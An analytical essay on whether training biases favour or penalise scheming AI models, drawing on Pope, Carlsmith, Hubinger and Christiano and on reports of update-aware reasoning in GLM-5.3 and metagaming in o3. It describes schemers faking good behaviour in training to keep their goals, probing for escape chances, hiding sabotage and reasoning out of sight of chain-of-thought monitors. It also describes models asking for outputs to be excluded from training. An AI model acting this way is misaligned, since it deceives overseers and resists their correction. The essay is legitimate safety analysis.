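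A shared filter may have an advantage partly because it adds up the gradient signal from every position. With 100 positions, the combined signal is 100 times as strong as the signal from one, while independent noise grows only about tenfold. Separate filters also have to improve independently, and each may be of little use until the others work.

Sharing weights can therefore change which solutions training finds, as well as how many parameters they need. This makes the evidence in earlier sections harder to interpret. When an unshared network learns a repeated computation badly, as in Zhu and colleagues' nested arithmetic, this may be because gradient descent couldn't find the copies of the computation, even if the network had plenty of parameters to hold them.

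### Several weak circuits instead of one

Networks trained on modular addition appear to compute more than they need to. Modular addition works like a clock. On a clock with 13 hours, 9 plus 7 is 3. A circuit can add $a$ and $b$ in this way by giving each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{13}\right),$$

where $k$ is a whole number from 1 to 6, called the circuit's frequency. The right answer scores 1. With $k=1$, the best wrong answers score 0.885, so a single circuit is enough if the arithmetic is exact.

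Hänni describes a different picture emerging from work by Vaintrob, Louis Jaburi and others on group operations, such as modular addition. In this picture, the trained network adds together the outputs of many small circuits, each only somewhat better than chance at picking the right answer. Hänni presents this description as plausible but still under development.

If premise 3 holds and the circuits use separate parameters, running two costs twice as much as running one. But the second circuit also makes the answer much clearer:

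| Circuits | Right answer | Best wrong answer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 1 | 0.885 | 0.115 |
| $k=1$ and $k=5$ | 2 | 0.689 | 1.311 |

A larger lead allows less precise weights, much as repeating a computation did in Murfet's example of error correction. With two circuits, each score can be off by 5.7 times as much before a wrong answer scores highest. If the weights can be less precise in the same proportion, each weight takes about 2.5 fewer bits. Two circuits then take fewer bits than one only if the single circuit needs less than about 5 bits per weight. At 8 bits per weight, the pair takes 11 bits for every 8 that the single circuit takes. The saving per weight is larger on bigger clocks, where a single circuit has a smaller lead, only 0.0015 with 113 hours.

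Minimising the norm favours the second circuit more strongly. Suppose a circuit's output is proportional to the product of its weights in two layers. For one circuit to match the lead of two, its output must be 11.4 times as large, which multiplies its sum of squared weights by 11.4. Adding the second circuit instead only doubles that sum. Weight decay can therefore favour more computation in this case, even in a network without weight sharing.

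Redundant circuits are consistent with a penalty on the precision or total size of the weights, but they are evidence against the simpler idea that training minimizes computation. Local search could also produce them. Random starting weights may contain weak versions of many circuits, and training may strengthen several at once because each reduces the error a little. For similar reasons, Vaintrob expects training to produce solutions with more separate parts than the best solution has.

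One could distinguish these explanations by removing all but one circuit from a trained network, strengthening the remaining circuit until the network makes no mistakes, and then training the network further with different amounts of weight decay. If new circuits appeared only with weight decay, that would suggest that the weight norm explains the redundancy. If the network kept its single circuit in every case, the original redundancy probably came from the way training began.

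## What the argument implies about models that scheme in training

Pope's argument came out of a dispute about one piece of extra computation, the reasoning by which a schemer decides to behave well in training so as to keep its own goals. Carlsmith imagines a model that is trained to collect gold coins but ends up with the goal of making as much hydrogen as possible. The model has to work out that training will change its goal if it does badly, and that if it does well it may later have the power to make hydrogen, so it should collect coins for now.

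A schemer's goal is short to specify, so a bias towards short descriptions favours schemers. But a schemer's reasoning takes extra steps, so a bias towards little computation counts against them. Carlsmith calls this second point a speed argument and reads Pope's objection as a version of it. Carlsmith also warns that simplicity and speed may not be fully separate, because the extra reasoning may need parameters of its own, as Pope claims it does.

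### What each model stores and works out

In Pope's comparison, a schemer has a goal, infers from that goal that it should do well in training, works out how to do well, and then does so. A model that isn't scheming needs only the last two steps. The first two steps need additional circuits, so fewer weight settings produce a schemer. The variety of possible goals doesn't make up for this, just as the variety of llamas didn't in the llama example.

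Hubinger replied that this comparison hides most of the work. Any capable model must somehow know what counts as doing well, and scheming might be an easy way to find out. Hubinger compares three models, one of which is "sycophantic", meaning that it aims at doing well in training for its own sake:

| Model | What it stores as its aim | What it works out |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | What its developers want | How to do that |
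| Sycophantic | What training rewards | How to get the reward |
| Schemer | Any long-term goal | Why doing well in training serves the goal, what training rewards, and how to get the reward |

Hubinger is unsure whether schemers or sycophantic models are more likely, but expects both to be more likely than aligned models in most cases that matter. So even if Pope's penalty rules out schemers, the trained model may still not be aligned.

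Hubinger agreed that the schemer's reasoning takes up parameters, but did not accept that a network can always save parameters by storing the result of that reasoning instead. If it could, trained networks would memorise every correct answer. Whether storing the result saves parameters depends on what the network has to store. "Do well in training" is a single instruction, but a list of what training rewards in every situation would be enormous.

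However, a sycophantic model doesn't need that list either. All three models contain a lot of information about the world, including how training works, and a sycophantic model needs only a pointer to that information. Hubinger frames the remaining question similarly, as whether it is easier to memorise such pointers or to deduce the same information from a goal. The schemer then saves at most the size of the pointer, which seems a weak reason to expect schemers.

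### Fifty bits against ten steps

Carlsmith tried to estimate how many parameters a model could save by scheming. Suppose that at most 1 per cent of a trillion-parameter model represents concepts as complex as honesty, and that it knows at least 10,000 of them. Each then takes at most a million parameters on average, or 0.0001 per cent of the model. A schemer with a one-parameter goal would save about that much if it could do without the concept of honesty, but it needs the concept to look honest in training.

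Carlsmith supposes that the model has $2^{50}$ concepts that could serve as goals. With an efficient code, a pointer to one of them needs no more than 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters.

In section 4.4 of the 2023 report, Carlsmith estimates how much computation the extra reasoning uses. He assumes a purely feedforward network with 1,000 layers, which can take just under 10,000 sequential steps for each input. Deciding to do well in training takes at least ten of those steps, and the model can't start on its task until it has decided. The decision therefore uses about 0.1 per cent of the computation that could have gone into the task. Carlsmith thinks it would be strange if saving 0.0001 per cent of the parameters outweighed this, and concludes that the extra reasoning probably hurts performance more than the simpler goal helps.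 He describes the calculation as "very initial and hazy".

One percentage measures computation and the other measures parameters. Pope's premises allow a more direct comparison, in bits. At 800 bits per step, as in the earlier examples, ten steps take 8,000 bits, while the simpler goal saves at most 50. The counting argument also adds at most 50 bits in the schemer's favor, because accepting any of $2^{50}$ goals multiplies the number of suitable weight settings by at most $2^{50}$. If a schemer needs new circuits for its reasoning, Pope is right by a wide margin.

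But a capable model probably already has circuits for planning and for predicting how people will react. A schemer then needs only enough extra weights to apply them to its own training. At 8 bits per weight, 50 bits is about six weights, so Hubinger's position requires either that this connection take very few weights or that the schemer's goal save more than 50 bits. The goal could save more, because real networks may not index their concepts efficiently, and some concepts may take many more weights than others to turn into goals. Nobody has measured how many weights the connection takes or how many bits the goal saves.

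The schemer might also store its conclusion instead of working it out each time. Carlsmith points out that a stored conclusion takes up space, much as a goal does. Training might also keep the conclusion, since it produces the good behaviour, and discard the goal that led to it, leaving a model that does well in training without scheming.

A schemer can't store the answer to every question, though. It must keep checking whether it has a real chance to escape human control, and developers may set traps that look like one. Carlsmith compares this to planning a coup in a surveillance state whose police constantly try to trick people into revealing themselves. Sabotaging its developers' work in the meantime would take still more reasoning, because the model would have to hide what it had done. But a schemer can skip the sabotage and behave exactly like a sycophantic model until an obvious opportunity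 comes. The speed argument gets weaker as the schemer attempts less before then.

### Would training notice the difference?

Carlsmith doubts that training is sensitive to differences as small as 0.1 per cent of the computation or 0.0001 per cent of the parameters. The size of the scratchpad that developers give a model, or when they stop training, could easily matter more. Carlsmith calls the resulting room for inefficiency "slack".

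If training followed volume exactly, even small differences in the number of constrained parameters would strongly affect which models it produced. The 1,000 parameters in the ten-step example are only a billionth of a trillion-parameter model, yet constraining them reduces the volume by a factor of $2^{8000}$. Even the 50 bits in favor of schemers would make them about $10^{15}$ times as common. Whether such differences matter therefore depends much more on premise 1 than on their share of the network, and the experiments comparing training with random sampling support that premise only loosely.

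Alex Turner, who joined the exchange, objected that people on both sides tend to describe an algorithm in English, argue that it would get a lower error than another, and conclude that gradient descent will pick it. Turner cited knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns from the outputs of a larger one and reaches a much lower error than it does with ordinary training. So ordinary training doesn't find the best solution the small network could express.

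Hubinger answered by holding training performance fixed at the level expected of powerful models and asking which algorithm reaches it most easily, given the network's inductive biases. Turner denied that we know training makes this trade-off the way the argument requires. This seems the more serious gap, because it affects Pope's case against expecting schemers as much as Hubinger's case for expecting them.

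Carlsmith thinks the strongest argument against expecting scheming may combine the claim that training would favor non-schemers because they reason less with the claim that training reliably produces the kind of model it favors. He finds both claims plausible but is less confident in them than Pope is.

### Can the smallest circuit be deceptive?

Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, removed the uncertainty about training by assuming a perfect search for small circuits. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", which predicts well only because doing so serves some goal of its own. Christiano suspected that it couldn't, because if part of the circuit decides whether to predict well and always decides "yes", replacing that part with a fixed "yes" would make the circuit smaller.

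This is close to Pope's argument, in a setting where every operation takes a gate. It is hard to turn into a proof, because the daemon's reasoning may be so mixed with the circuit's useful work that no efficient procedure can separate them. Christiano also thought the answer had little direct importance for real systems, because almost all realistic learning procedures strongly favour simplicity. Christiano's example was weight sharing in neural networks.

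One commenter proposed a counterexample in which the circuit predicts what Christiano would say after thinking for $n$ steps, for any $n$ up to $k$. The obvious circuit chains together $k$ copies of a one-step simulation and selects the output of copy $n$. Leaving out the selector makes the circuit smaller, but it then always gives the answer after $k$ steps. That answer is still correct in training if the simulated Christiano refuses to change his answer during the extra steps on any question that training might include. On other questions, he could use those steps to change it. The example is contrived, but it shows that the smallest circuit may leave out the part that prevents a simulated person from answering differently outside training.

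*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) gives a more general argument. If a circuit must handle widely varied tasks, the smallest one might not contain a solution to each. Instead, it would search for a policy that suits the current task and then run it. For example, given training data and an image to classify, it could search for a classifier that fits the data and run that on the image. The smallest circuit that can do this search doesn't necessarily find the smallest policy.

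For example, suppose a quick search takes a million gates and finds a policy that needs another 2,000 to run. A more thorough search takes ten million gates and finds one that needs only 1,000. The quick search gives the smaller circuit overall, 1,002,000 gates against 10,001,000, although it runs the larger policy. If quick searches favour short programs, and if the shortest program for some task is a schemer, then the smallest circuit will run a schemer on that task. Hubinger then merges all the tasks into one. The smallest circuit for this combined task is therefore deceptive on some inputs.

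A commenter pointed out that the merging step would work for any property of a circuit, because it uses no facts about deception or search. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on Hubinger's assumptions that the smallest circuit searches for policies and that at least one policy it finds is deceptive.

Rohin Shah questioned the assumption about searching. People train image classifiers because they can't write one by hand, but a program that already contained the classifier would be faster than one that first had to learn it. He argued that the pressure that removes deceptive reasoning should therefore remove the search too. Hubinger answered that some families of tasks are too large for a program to contain every solution in advance. For instance, it is hard to do better than something like gradient descent at finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. Shah agreed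 that a lookup table would fail on such tasks, but still expected good built-in heuristics to beat general-purpose learning.

Hubinger's counterexample therefore shows how a guarantee could fail, but not that it fails for any known task. It also doesn't refute Christiano's point for circuits that don't learn while they run. But language models learn new procedures from examples in their prompts, so even a strong bias towards small circuits in their weights might not extend to those procedures.

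### When a schemer can write its reasoning down

Carlsmith cautions that the 0.1 per cent estimate might not apply to recurrent models, and the same caution extends to models that have memory or can do the extra reasoning in parallel with the task. Today's reasoning models have a form of recurrence and memory in their chain of thought, and they reuse all their weights to generate each new token.

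Suppose Carlsmith's network writes 10,000 tokens before it answers. It can now take up to 100 million steps in sequence, and the ten-step decision uses one ten-millionth of them. If the network writes its decision in a 20-token sentence, the sentence takes up 0.2 per cent of the text. The network then has to decide only once per answer, because later tokens can refer back to that sentence.

The model still needs weights for its goal, for each kind of reasoning step, and for starting to reason about its own training. A model trained to reason about many subjects will already have the weights for most of these steps. So Pope's penalty, if it is real, applies to computation within a single forward pass, and a schemer that reasons in text can largely avoid it.

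In 2023 Pope also doubted that networks do much hidden inference, and cited the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". Carlsmith didn't consider this strong evidence about scheming. The reversal curse applies to facts that a model recalls from its weights, not to statements it has just written. Greenblatt found that recent models can chain two or three recalled facts without writing anything, so short hidden inferences are now possible.

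Developers could add a speed penalty of their own. Carlsmith mentions putting models under time pressure, limiting their computation, and making them plan in text that people can read. The first two may also make a model less capable. Readable text lets people see the extra steps, though it doesn't increase the penalty for them.

A looped model could repeat steps without new parameters and without writing them down. According to The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, a technique that improved the performance of OpenAI's Astra also makes the model reveal less of its thinking. The article's keywords include "recurrent depth", another name for looping. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that Astra may reuse weights inside a forward pass. If Astra does reuse them, Pope's penalty wouldn't reliably prevent long hidden reasoning, and someone reading the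 model's chain of thought wouldn't reliably detect it.

### Models that reason about their own training

Some recent models do reason about how training will change them. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, describe transcripts from standard tests of the language model GLM-5.3. The model occasionally considered that training might reinforce what it was about to do, making future models more likely to do the same, and it sometimes took this into account when choosing how to act. Nobody had prompted it to consider this, and the tests didn't mention training or future models.

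Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. A schemer needs it to predict which behaviour will protect its goals. But GLM-5.3 appeared to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended, so the transcripts don't show that it had a schemer's goals, even though it used a schemer's method. OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* reports similar behaviour during reinforcement learning, including requests to exclude an output from training or give it a negative reward.

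Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3's habit grew out of reasoning about rewards during reinforcement learning. Work on an earlier model makes this plausible. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI tracked its o3 model through a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and included no alignment tasks. Over this stage, the share of answers on alignment tests in which o3 said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. More general reasoning about grading and oversight, which OpenAI calls metagaming, also increased. In one test it became more common while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there.

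These results count against a simple prediction that training removes any reasoning about training. They don't count against Pope's premises, because the models wrote this reasoning in a chain of thought. The reasoning may also have been useful, whereas the llama was wasted. OpenAI suspects that metagaming is broadly useful for getting a high reward, which fits Hubinger's view that working out what training rewards can be worth the extra computation. But a sycophantic model would reason about its reward too. Distinguishing it from a schemer would require finding out whether the model pursues reward for its own sake or for some later goal, which OpenAI warns may be hard to determine.

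Later training, including alignment training, reduced metagaming much more in some tests than in others. In a test that pressures the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of answers, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the large drop happened because the model learned to act well for good reasons or because it stopped writing its metagaming down.

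If o3 still does this reasoning silently, Pope's penalty applies again, unless the model is looped. The penalty is very small for a large model making a ten-step decision. Repeatedly checking whether an apparent chance to escape is a trap could take far more steps, which would be much harder to fit into a single pass without a loop.
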